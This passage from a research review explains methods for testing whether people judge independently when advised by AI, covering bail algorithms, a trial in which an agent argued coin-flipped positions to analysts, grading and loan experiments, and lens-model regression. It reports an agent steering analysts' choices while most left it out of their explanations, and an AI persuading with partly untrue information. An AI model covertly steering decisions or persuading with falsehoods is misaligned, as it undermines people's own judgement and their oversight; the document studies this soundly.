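The judge beat the formula in Dane County and most judges lost to the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies made different comparisons. Dane County's formula had to use its own cut-off, which put far more people on cash bail than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues in effect moved the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge. A formula that ranks people well but recommends cash bail too readily could do badly in the first comparison and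 well in the second. The settings also differed. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out.

### What other courts add

Recommendations have had a larger effect elsewhere. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that recommendations change how risky certain decisions are for the judge. For example, a judge may find it safer to release someone if she can later point to a recommendation that supported the decision.

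Incentives can change how often judges follow an algorithm's recommendations without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A court's average can also hide large differences between judges. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time.

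*Man and machine*, the 2026 review, concludes that AI tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions. It reports frequent overrides and little sign that judges rely on the tools too much. The small effect in Dane County is better evidence against over-reliance than the override rates are, because a judge can override often and still defer in the remaining cases. The evidence is limited. A meta-analysis of 22 studies in the review found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Most of the tools are simple scoring formulas, not language models that can argue a case, and the review found no second randomised trial in a working court.

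The review also warns that arrests and convictions are imperfect measures of crime, since the police never hear about many offences and look harder for them in some places than in others. Even the outcomes a court can see therefore partly reflect police work. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure.

### When earlier recommendations affect later decisions

The Dane County trial randomized each hearing separately, so the same judge could see the recommendation in one hearing and not in the next. After several hundred hearings, she may have learned how the formula treats a missed court date and started to treat it the same way. The formula would then influence her decisions even when she wasn't shown its recommendation. The 69.9 per cent agreement in those hearings might be higher than it was before the trial, and the 5.6-point difference might understate the formula's influence.

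Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit such carry-over by using only first arrests. That helps if a judge remembers an arrestee's earlier score, but it can't stop her from learning how the formula works. An earlier test of the Dane County data found no sign of carry-over. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note that the test may have been too weak to detect any. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool.

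They propose measuring four separate effects. Suppose that, a year into a trial, judges who have never had the tool are right 80 per cent of the time, judges using it for the first time 84 per cent, judges who have had it all year 82 per cent, and judges who had it all year but have just lost it 77 per cent.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the tool, compared with never | 82 − 80 = 2 |
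| Immediate | Using it for the first time, compared with never | 84 − 80 = 4 |
| Habituation | Always had it, compared with using it for the first time | 82 − 84 = −2 |
| Skilling | Just lost it, compared with never | 77 − 80 = −3 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. Here the tool helps straight away, but the benefit halves as judges get used to it, and they become worse at deciding without it. A trial that switched the tool on and off from hearing to hearing might compare about 82 with about 77. It would show a benefit of 5 points, although giving judges the tool permanently would bring only 2. The extra 3 points would come from judges getting worse at deciding without the tool.

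Such a trial can mislead even if unaided decisions don't change. A judge who sees recommendations in only half her hearings has less time to become dependent on them, or tired of them, than one who sees them in every hearing. Wang and Baiocchi work through three simple models, in which people come to trust the tool too much, ignore it, or gradually learn when to trust it. In all three, randomising case by case gives a biased estimate of what would happen if everyone always had the tool.

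Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases. Some judges have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it on different dates. The tester can then make all four comparisons on any given date. Measuring the skilling effect would also test Mitchell and colleagues' claim that overseeing AI makes people worse at the task itself. But the tester can't tell from a negative habituation effect alone whether people have begun to copy the tool or to ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend following up with interviews.

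This design needs many decision-makers. With monthly changes over a year there are 24 possible schedules, so a court would need at least 24 judges to put one on each, and many more for precise results. A smaller court could randomly assign each judge to have the tool always or never, which gives the global effect but can't separate the other effects. Either way, judges must not influence one another, which is hard to ensure if they socialize. The tool must also stay the same throughout the trial. A risk formula is easy to keep fixed, but if a company updates its language model every few months, the tool will change while the judges are still getting used to it.

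## Randomising the AI's preference when no single answer is right

A judgement call has no single right answer, unlike a bail decision, which is right or wrong even when the court never finds out which. A tester who marks yield per hectare as the correct measure of farm productivity therefore learns only how often the analyst shares that preference. A panel of experts doesn't help much, because if six out of ten prefer yield per hectare, the other four haven't made a mistake.

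Such choices often follow from what people already believe. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a reanalysis of the immigration study in which many research teams worked on the same data. The researchers' beliefs about whether immigration weakens support for social policy were a major reason their estimates differed. Those beliefs affected the results through eight choices, such as which countries and survey waves to include.

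When no single answer is right, a tester can still measure how far people's choices depend on the AI. For each person and each decision, a coin flip determines which of two defensible options the AI favours. The tester then compares how often people choose option A when the AI favours A with how often they choose it when the AI favours B. If 80 per cent choose A either way, the AI's preference made no difference on average. If 80 per cent choose A when the AI favours it and 30 per cent when the AI favours B, the AI's preference shifted the share by 50 percentage points. The tester doesn't need ground truth or have to interrupt people for a first answer.

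### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdagdelen and colleagues used this design in the October 2026 trial with the invented farming cooperative. The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the team's summary, presents the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

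Each analyst made four analytical decisions and then recommended whether to expand or end the advisory service. The choice of comparison method shows why more than one answer was defensible. Farms joined the service voluntarily, so those that joined may have been better run from the start. One method compares them with the other farms and adjusts for differences recorded in the data, but it goes wrong if the data omit an important one. The other method compares how much each group changed over time, which cancels out lasting differences but goes wrong if the farms that joined were already improving faster. The choice depends on which problem the analyst considers more serious.

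On each of the five decisions, the agent made the best honest case for its "lean", the researchers' term for the side the coin flip gave it. According to KIberblick, none of the analysts suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

The researchers registered four quantities to measure. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the AI's lean made no difference.

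| What the researchers measured | Effect of the lean, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of option in the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
| Final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |

A tester who copies this design should check that the agent argues for its assigned side. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* also gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief and found no detectable change in their average estimates. An instruction to hold a belief may therefore affect an agent much less than an instruction to argue for an option. If the agent never argues for its side, a small effect on the person's decisions does not show whether the person judged independently.

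### How 72 and 86 fit together

In the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time. This figure and the 72-point effect describe the same choices. An analyst who ignored the agent would still choose its side about half the time, because the coin is equally likely to land on either option.

Suppose that the lean settles 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, the analyst would choose the same option whichever side the agent took, and the coin puts the agent on her side in half of them. Agent and analyst then match in 72 + 14 = 86 choices. If *f* is the share of choices that match the lean and *s* is the share that the lean settles,

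$$f = s + \frac{1-s}{2}, \qquad s = 2f - 1 = 2 \times 0.86 - 1 = 0.72$$

The 72 per cent estimate assumes that analysts never deliberately choose against the agent's preference. If they did so in 5 choices out of 100, they would have to follow its preference in 77 to produce the same 86 matches. The agent would not affect the other 18 choices, and half of those would match by chance, giving 77 + 9 = 86. So, apart from sampling error, 72 per cent is the smallest share of choices in which the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent preferred.

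With more than two options, fewer matches happen by chance. If the AI is equally likely to favour any of *k* options, and again nobody reacts against it, the share of choices it settles is (*kf* − 1)/(*k* − 1). A match rate of 86 per cent with four options would mean the AI settled about 81 per cent of the choices.

Fifty people is a small sample, but the effect remains large after allowing for sampling error. If all 200 analytical choices were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 86 per cent would be about 5 points. If each analyst's four choices were so alike that they counted as one, it would be about 10. The margin on the 72 points is twice as wide, between 10 and 20 points.

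The trial can't identify which analysts deferred. Someone who ignored the agent would still match all four of its preferences one time in 16, so about three out of 50 such people would appear to have followed it every time. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With so few people, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between beginners and veterans.

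The 72-point difference also does not measure what would change if an institution introduced the agent, because it compares two agents that argue for opposite sides. Suppose that 70 per cent of analysts would choose yield per hectare with no agent, 95 per cent with an agent that favours it, and 23 per cent with one that opposes it. The difference between the agents is 72 points, but the first has moved the share by 25 points and the second by 47. A randomly chosen third group without AI, as in the test on physicians, would separate the two effects.

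### When the analyst already had a view

KIberblick reports that when the agent argued against a side analysts had already taken, they switched 60 per cent of the time. Since the effect was 53 points, only about 7 per cent would have switched when the agent agreed with them. This helps to rule out simple second thoughts as the cause, because those should also have made analysts switch when the agent agreed. However, the agent's agreement may have made them more settled in their view.

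Sixty per cent is high compared with the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, in which people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about 29 per cent of the time. Most of those people were answering questions that had a right answer, whereas the analysts were choosing between two sound options and so had less to lose by switching. The agent could also argue for its option.

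Most of the agent's influence probably didn't come from changing analysts' minds. In 77 per cent of decisions, it gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers think many analysts had no opinion at that point. The 53-point estimate therefore probably comes from a small part of the data. In 39 per cent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position of their own nor asked about alternatives.

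### How small choices settle the recommendation

Final recommendations differed by 17 points depending on which way the AI leaned. Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the trial had a quarter as much data on recommendations as on analytical choices. The difference could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be about twice as large.

The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly. Suppose the data show a productivity gain of 5 per cent when the analyst uses yield per hectare and 2 per cent when she uses yield per unit of cost. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. Once the agent has persuaded her to use yield per unit of cost, she is likely to recommend ending the service even if the agent offers no opinion on whether to end it. In the trial, the four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61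 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

That analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, which leaves only about three analysts for each. Still, a tester who randomises only the AI's final recommendation could conclude that people decide for themselves, even though the agent has already influenced the steps leading to their decision.

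The researchers also checked whether the AI's lean led analysts to make recommendations that their own estimates did not support, such as expanding a service whose gain fell short of the board's test. This measure is useful for judgement calls because a recommendation can contradict the analyst's own findings even when nobody knows the right answer. The effect was 23 points, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

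### What the analysts remembered and how they explained it

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, analysts who always followed the agent's lean were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

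Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The trial supports this, but it doesn't show that the analysts were hiding the agent's role or were unaware of it. Someone who has to justify using yield per hectare will naturally talk about farms rather than who suggested it. An analyst who had chosen yield per hectare without the agent might also have used the same arguments, because there are only so many good ones. To allow for this, a tester can count how often those arguments appear among analysts whose agent favoured the other option. Wording that nearly matches the agent's is harder to explain as coincidence.

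An older experiment with estate agents gives clearer evidence that people can misjudge what influenced them. As The Transmitter describes it, researchers changed the asking prices on property listings, and the prices swayed estate agents' judgements as much as undergraduates'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the estate agents denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. The analysts in the 2026 trial left the AI agent out of their explanations, which is weaker evidence than a denial.

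### How much of this carries over to ordinary work

*The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) summarises an essay by the management scholar Nicolai Foss, who warns against reading the trial's figures as the rate at which experts generally defer to AI. The client was fictional, the decision had no real consequences, and hidden instructions had strengthened the agent's preferences. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farm advice, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agricultural economist with a long-held view on how to measure productivity might have been much harder to sway.

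The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis that suits their results, and it gives less protection once some data may already exist. A reasonable change of analysis is unlikely to remove a 72-point effect, so the late registration matters more for the weaker results, such as the 17-point effect on the recommendation. A new trial with a plan registered before anyone starts would resolve this concern.

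An ordinary agent may argue less forcefully, but it still has preferences. In 123 runs without an assigned side, the agent chose the same combination of options 91 per cent of the time. The coin flips in the trial spread the agent's influence evenly over both options, but in ordinary use the agent would push most analysts in the same direction.

Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four analytical choices, and that an ordinary agent is as persuasive as the one in the trial. If it always favours the same options, 86 per cent of analysts will choose its side each time. If the four choices are independent, the share who choose its side on all four is

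$$0.86^4 \approx 0.55$$

Without the agent, only 1 in 16 would choose that combination. The persuasiveness assumption probably makes the 55 per cent figure too high, but a weaker agent would still make analyses more alike. In Foss's example, three departments recommend the same investment after using the same AI system. Their agreement may come from shared premises that none of them examined, even though it looks like three independent opinions.

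### Fewer serious errors with the agent

Some people chose to do the analysis without the agent. 凤凰网 reports that 55 per cent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it.

These people were not a randomly chosen control group and may have been less skilled or less familiar with the tools, so the agent may not have caused the whole difference. But a gap of 49 points is large, and an agent that writes and checks code could plausibly prevent many errors. Anthropic also sells this agent, which is another reason to want a randomised comparison from someone else.

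The benefit may not appear in every task. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals as they used the same agent for a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though they then finished less of the test. Here too, people chose how much to delegate, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between the participants.

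The agent can reduce errors and still determine which defensible option people choose. A reviewer who checked the cooperative's analyses only for errors would find fewer of them and might approve every analysis. The choice of yield per hectare would pass this check because it was defensible.

### Following a good argument

Someone could object that the analysts were exercising judgement when they followed the agent. Suppose an analyst hears a sound argument for yield per hectare, checks it against the data and accepts it. If the coin had landed the other way, she might have heard an equally sound argument for yield per unit of cost and accepted it just as carefully. A group of analysts like her would follow the agent's preference every time, even though each had weighed the reasons they were given.

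The analysts also had some grounds for trusting the agent. In ordinary work, a capable agent's preference is some evidence about which option suits the data. Here coin flips determined the preference, so it was not evidence, but the analysts had no way to know this. Foss points out that deference can be useful, since an AI may suggest better assumptions or catch errors. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith, who argues that it is often rational to defer to a machine whose advice is reliably better than one's own.

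Smith's argument is strongest for decisions with a better and a worse answer. It applies less well when two options are equally defensible and the choice depends on what someone values. A cooperative has reason to care about yield per hectare if it is short of land, and about yield per unit of cost if it is short of money. Agrawal and colleagues would say that working out which matters more is the judgement. If the AI's lean determined 72 per cent of the choices, then those choices didn't come from the experience and priorities the client hired the analysts for, however carefully the analysts listened.

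KIberblick quotes the researchers' explanation that the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. Someone who accepts a good argument without considering the opposing one has done only part of the judging, because they haven't compared the two. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first.

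It is less clear what the agent's influence replaced. Without it, an analyst might have thought hard about the cooperative's needs or just used the method she learned first. A persuasive human colleague might have influenced her just as much. The trial had no randomly chosen group without an agent and no group with a human adviser, so we can't tell from it whether analysts with AI use their own judgement less than they otherwise would. It also can't separate persuasion from deference, which would require varying the reasons and the recommendation independently.

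The trial does measure influence well. Foss uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority (the right to make a decision) and real authority (effective control over it). The analysts had formal authority over all their choices, but the agent had much of the real authority over the analytical ones, whether the analysts found its arguments convincing or simply went along with them.

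A low score on this kind of test would not prove that someone had used judgement either, since an analyst who always uses the same method out of habit is unaffected by the agent's preference. People will also resist that preference if one option is plainly bad. Before the trial, a tester should therefore give the task to a separate group without AI and check that a reasonable number of people choose each option.

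Like Mitchell and colleagues, Smith worries that people will lose the abilities they need to control a machine. He argues that repeatedly deferring to the machine over a career may have this effect even if each decision to defer is sensible, especially where institutions ask people for reasons only when they depart from its advice. A trial of about an hour can't test for such a gradual loss.

### The same grades with a different label

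In the analyst trial, the agent's preference always came with its arguments. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos instead changed only the apparent source of the advice. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes their preregistered experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which two groups of education experts graded the same student work with the same recommended grades in front of them. The researchers told one group that the recommendations came from an AI and the other that they came from a human grader.

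When a recommended grade seemed too harsh, the experts tended to raise it, and they raised it more if they believed it came from an AI. Parker reports that the "equity gap" was 22 per cent larger in the AI group. If that gap is the average correction, it could have grown from 1 mark to 1.22 or from 5 marks to 6.1, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much the AI label affected a student's grade.

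The researchers suggest that experts respect a human grader's severity as a professional judgement but feel freer to overrule a machine. The experts deferred less to the AI than to a human, but its grades may still have influenced theirs. Suppose an expert working alone would give an essay 70 marks, and the recommended grade is 60. If she gives 64 when she thinks the recommendation came from a human and 66 when she thinks it came from an AI, she has corrected the AI more, but its grade has still lowered hers by 4 marks. To detect this, a tester needs a third group that grades without any recommendation.

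Parker treats the extra correction as a bias in how people supervise AI. The experiment shows that experts applied different standards to identical grades, but not which standard was better. They may have been too quick to correct the AI, or too reluctant to correct a human colleague. Parker suggests hiding the source of a recommendation until the expert has given her own grade, which would remove the difference in treatment without anyone deciding which standard was right.

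A tester could combine the two designs with two coin flips, one to set which option the adviser favours and one to set whether the analyst believes the adviser is an AI or a person. If the adviser's preference moved choices by 70 points under the AI label and 50 under the human label, the extra 20 points would come from the belief that the adviser was an AI. If the effect were 70 points under both labels, the analysts would be responding to the advice the same way whoever they thought had given it.

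## Testing which facts and reasons the human responds to

Changing the AI's preference or its label shows how far a decision depends on the adviser. To find out what else the decision depends on, a tester can change the facts of the case or the adviser's reasons. Someone who is judging the case should decide differently when a relevant fact changes, even if the AI's proposal stays the same, but not when only an irrelevant fact changes.

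### Recognising a reason and acting on it

This idea comes from philosophical work on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, argue that people control an action when it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain that responding to reasons has two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. For example, someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket should be able to recognise that a price of $5 million is a good reason not to buy it, and if she recognises that, she should also recognise that $6 million is too much. Reactivity is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza set a lower standard for reactivity, requiring only that the person would act on a good reason in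 at least one possible situation.

Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan to an applicant who missed some payments because of the bank's own error. One loan officer overlooks the error, and another notices it but doesn't dare to override the AI. Both refuse the loan. If a tester asks them to list the important facts before deciding, only the second will mention the error. Better training might help the first officer, while the second may need a manager who tolerates overrides.

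Todd and Tognazzini object to Fischer and Ravizza's theory by imagining a man, Tony, who recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except for one person's. Tony seems to meet the theory's conditions, yet it seems wrong to blame him for slapping that person, because he could not recognise the reason against it. Similarly, an officer may respond well to income, debts and missed payments but be unable to take account of the illness that explains why one applicant missed them. A test of her general sensitivity to reasons would not show whether she considered that illness.

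### A small test with paired cases

In an invented example, a bank prepares three versions of a loan application. In the first, the applicant missed three payments on an earlier loan. The second adds that the bank's error caused the missed payments. The third differs from the first only in the applicant's first name. The tester gives each loan officer one version at random and uses a separate coin flip to decide whether the AI recommends refusal or approval. The table shows how many officers approve the loan.

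| Version of the application | AI recommends refusal | AI recommends approval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed three payments | 20% | 60% |
| Missed them because of the bank's error | 65% | 85% |
| Missed three payments, different first name | 21% | 61% |

Each column shows the effect of the facts with the proposal held constant. The bank's error raises approvals by 45 points when the AI recommends refusal and by 25 when it recommends approval, while the name makes almost no difference. Across the first row, the proposal shifts decisions by 40 points. These officers respond to both the error and the proposal. If they had copied the AI, the error would have made no difference in either column.

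Suppose instead that the tester lets the AI see the new fact and change its recommendation from refusal to approval. Approvals would rise from 20 to 85 per cent, but officers who copied the AI without reading the file would also seem to respond to the error.

An unchanged decision doesn't always mean that the person missed the fact. An officer may notice the bank's error and still refuse because the applicant earns too little. The tester should therefore choose applications close to the line between approval and refusal. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts are relevant. The law sometimes settles this, for instance by forbidding lenders to consider race, but often it is a matter of judgement. An officer who saw two versions of an application side by side would spot the difference, so the test usually gives each version to a different group and can't show which individuals responded.

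Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found that people can respond to a case even while an AI influences them. They asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so 31.8 per cent of the time. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

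The physicians often adjusted the recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it. When it was poor, they chose a treatment one step away from it in 38.8 per cent of cases, compared with 25.5 per cent for unaided physicians. When it was good, they did so less often than unaided physicians. A tester who counted only exact matches would have missed these adjustments. Seeing a recommendation made physicians more likely to choose exactly that treatment, by about the same amount whether it was good or poor, which would have looked like indiscriminate reliance. However, the good and poor recommendations came up in different cases, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the pattern.

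### Recovering the weight of each fact

Changing one fact at a time is slow when a file contains dozens, so the tester can use policy capturing instead. A person judges many cases whose facts vary, and the tester uses regression to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. For yes-or-no decisions, the tester can use logistic regression, as in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, which models whether nurses considered a patient at risk.

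The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model adds a comparison with what really happens. In an example from Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and judged how severe the disease was. The visible features of the slides are the cues. The researchers fit one regression that predicts the physician's judgement from the cues and another that predicts the patient's survival from the same cues. The lens model equation then breaks down the physician's accuracy:

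$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

- *r*<sub>a</sub>, achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- *R*<sub>e</sub>, predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues.
- *R*<sub>s</sub>, consistency, is the correlation between the judgements and the best linear prediction of them from the cues.
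- *G*, matching, is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. It is high when the person weights the cues in much the same way as the outcomes depend on them.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It can be above zero if the person uses a relevant fact that the tester left out, or combines the facts in a useful way that a weighted sum can't express.

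Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 sets of tasks. The averages were 0.81 for *G*, 0.79 for *R*<sub>e</sub>, 0.80 for *R*<sub>s</sub> and 0.05 for *C*. Putting these into the equation gives

$$0.81 \times 0.79 \times 0.80 + 0.05\sqrt{(1-0.79^2)(1-0.80^2)} \approx 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53$$

The actual average achievement was 0.55, which differs slightly from the equation's result because the equation holds for each person but not exactly for averages. If a typical judge had applied the same weights with perfect consistency, the first term would have been 0.64 instead of 0.51. This helps explain why a formula fitted to experts' decisions can outperform the experts.

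Low consistency can be misleading, though. A nurse who responds to a patient's grey skin will seem erratic if the tester hasn't included skin colour as a cue. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average *C* of 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them. This suggests that people in the first group used information the researchers had not recorded.

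A judgement call has no outcome to check the decision against, but the tester can still estimate how much weight the person gives each fact and compare those weights with the institution's priorities. According to *Whose Alignment?* (2026), earlier research found that practitioners' decisions gave facts different weights from those in their organisations' guidelines. Such a gap doesn't show who was right, since the practitioners may have had good reasons to depart from the guidelines.

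The weights also don't show how the person thought. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber point out in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) that the regression assumes the same weights in every case, whereas people may use different cues in different cases. An officer who looks at income first and stops there if it is very low isn't adding up weighted facts, but a weighted sum may still predict her decisions well. The method also needs many decisions per person. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, people made an average of 88 judgements each.

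### Separating the proposal from the facts

It might seem enough to add the AI's proposal to the regression as one more cue. That fails when the AI computes its proposal from the same facts. Suppose an AI rates loan applicants on income *I* and debt *D*, both on a standard scale:

$$A = 0.6I - 0.4D$$

One officer ignores this rating but happens to weight income and debt in the same way. Another copies it. A third averages it with her own rating, which is the same as the AI's. All three give every applicant a rating of 0.6*I* − 0.4*D*, so regression cannot distinguish them, even with a million cases. The lens model equation leads to the same conclusion if we treat the AI's proposal as the outcome. *R*<sub>e</sub> is then 1 and the second term disappears, so the ratings of an officer with a *G* of 0.9 and an *R*<sub>s</sub> of 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72 with the AI's, even if she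 had never seen them.

The solution is to add a random amount *R* to the AI's rating, unrelated to the facts. The third officer's rating becomes

$$0.3I - 0.2D + 0.5(0.6I - 0.4D + R) = 0.6I - 0.4D + 0.5R$$

A regression on income, debt and *R* gives a coefficient of 0.5 on *R*, which is the weight the officer gives the proposal. The officer's total weight on income is 0.6, and subtracting half of the AI's weight on income, which is 0.3, leaves the officer's own weight of 0.3. The coefficient on *R* would be 0 for the officer who ignores the AI and 1 for the one who copies it.

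Real AI systems use more facts than any tester will list, so the cues won't predict their proposals perfectly, and the software will produce an estimate even without *R*, though an unreliable one. If the AI and the officer both respond to something the tester left out, such as a worrying letter in the file, the regression will count their shared response as influence.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the proposal while keeping the facts the same. They showed 400 South Korean employees the returns and risks of 11 pension products and asked them to divide an imaginary balance between them. Each person then saw one of two AI recommendations at random, an aggressive portfolio or a cautious one, and could revise their choice. Two AI models had produced the portfolios from the same table of facts. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations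 carried over into people's final portfolios. This measures the influence of the proposals, but doesn't show whether people found them convincing or just trusted the AI.

### Varying the strength of the argument

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguish two routes to persuasion. *ISSA Proceedings 2002* (2002) explains that people on the central route examine the arguments, while people on the peripheral route respond to other features of the message. Someone who defers to an AI because it is an AI is on the peripheral route. A tester can distinguish the two routes by having the AI make the same recommendation with strong arguments, weak arguments or none, chosen at random.

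Suppose an agent recommends one of two measures of farm productivity, and this shifts analysts' choices toward that measure by 70 percentage points when the agent gives good arguments, 35 when it gives bad ones and 30 when it gives none. The good arguments added 40 points to the effect of the recommendation alone. If the shift were 70 points in all three cases, the arguments would have made no difference, and deference would be the more likely explanation. The 30-point shift from the recommendation alone may not all be deference, because a recommendation can prompt people to think of the reasons for themselves.

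Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how 663 people in Britain respond to the reasons an AI gives for its advice. In one of their dilemmas, you have agreed to sell your uncle an old laptop for $200 and then find you could get $300 for it online. People gave an answer, read an AI's advice to choose the selfish option, and answered again. One group saw good reasons for the advice. A second saw only the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length the same. A third saw absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

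The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the published averages imply that good reasons moved them about 10. The 3-point difference is within the margin of error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance. Absurd reasons moved answers 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. In two other experiments, they detected no effect from whether people thought the adviser was a human or an AI, or from whether the AI had given good advice before.

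These results are good evidence that people notice nonsense, but weaker evidence that they ignore good reasons, because the margin of error means good reasons could have added as many as 7 points. The restated dilemma also mentioned the higher price, which is the main reason to sell online, so the group given "no reasons" still saw one. And since no group answered twice without advice, some of the change in answers could have come from people reconsidering on their own.

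Choi and colleagues also found no detectable difference when they added a short rationale to the recommended portfolio. Here too, people without the rationale could already see the risks and returns it covered. A better test would use reasons that people can't easily find themselves, such as a problem in data that only the AI has checked.

Explanations can also convince people of wrong answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI who read a written explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 per cent. The first group could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, but this doesn't prove that they deferred to the AI, because an explanation for a wrong answer can be convincing.

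Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* discusses two studies of political persuasion by AI and argues that they are good news for human rationality, since people were persuaded mostly by evidence and argument. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* describes an experiment with nearly 77,000 British participants in which the AI was most convincing when it supplied a lot of information, even though some of it was untrue. People may therefore respond to what look like reasons without checking them. To detect this, a tester has to vary the truth of the AI's claims independently of their number.

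The tester also needs a definition of a strong argument. According to *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, researchers often call an argument strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test. Arguments chosen this way can be expected to persuade more people, so their success is little evidence of whether people can recognise a good argument. For a loan decision, a better criterion might be whether the file supports the claim and whether the claim is relevant to repayment.

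*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write suitable material. For each of eight everyday dilemmas, the researchers wrote four replies, pairing each of two recommendations with each of two values that could justify it. For example, an AI could advise a parent to turn down a promotion because children need their parents, or because saying no now leaves room for a better offer later. The researchers kept a dilemma only if independent readers identified the intended recommendation and the intended value at least 85 per cent of the time. The 121 participants then chose which adviser they would rather ask. The most common choice, at 40 per cent, was an adviser that reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. People evidently notice reasons when they choose an adviser, but the experiment didn't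 measure whether the reasons changed their decisions.

### Watching people decide

A tester can also leave the case unchanged and record what people do while they decide. These records are often more useful for ruling out judgement than for confirming it.

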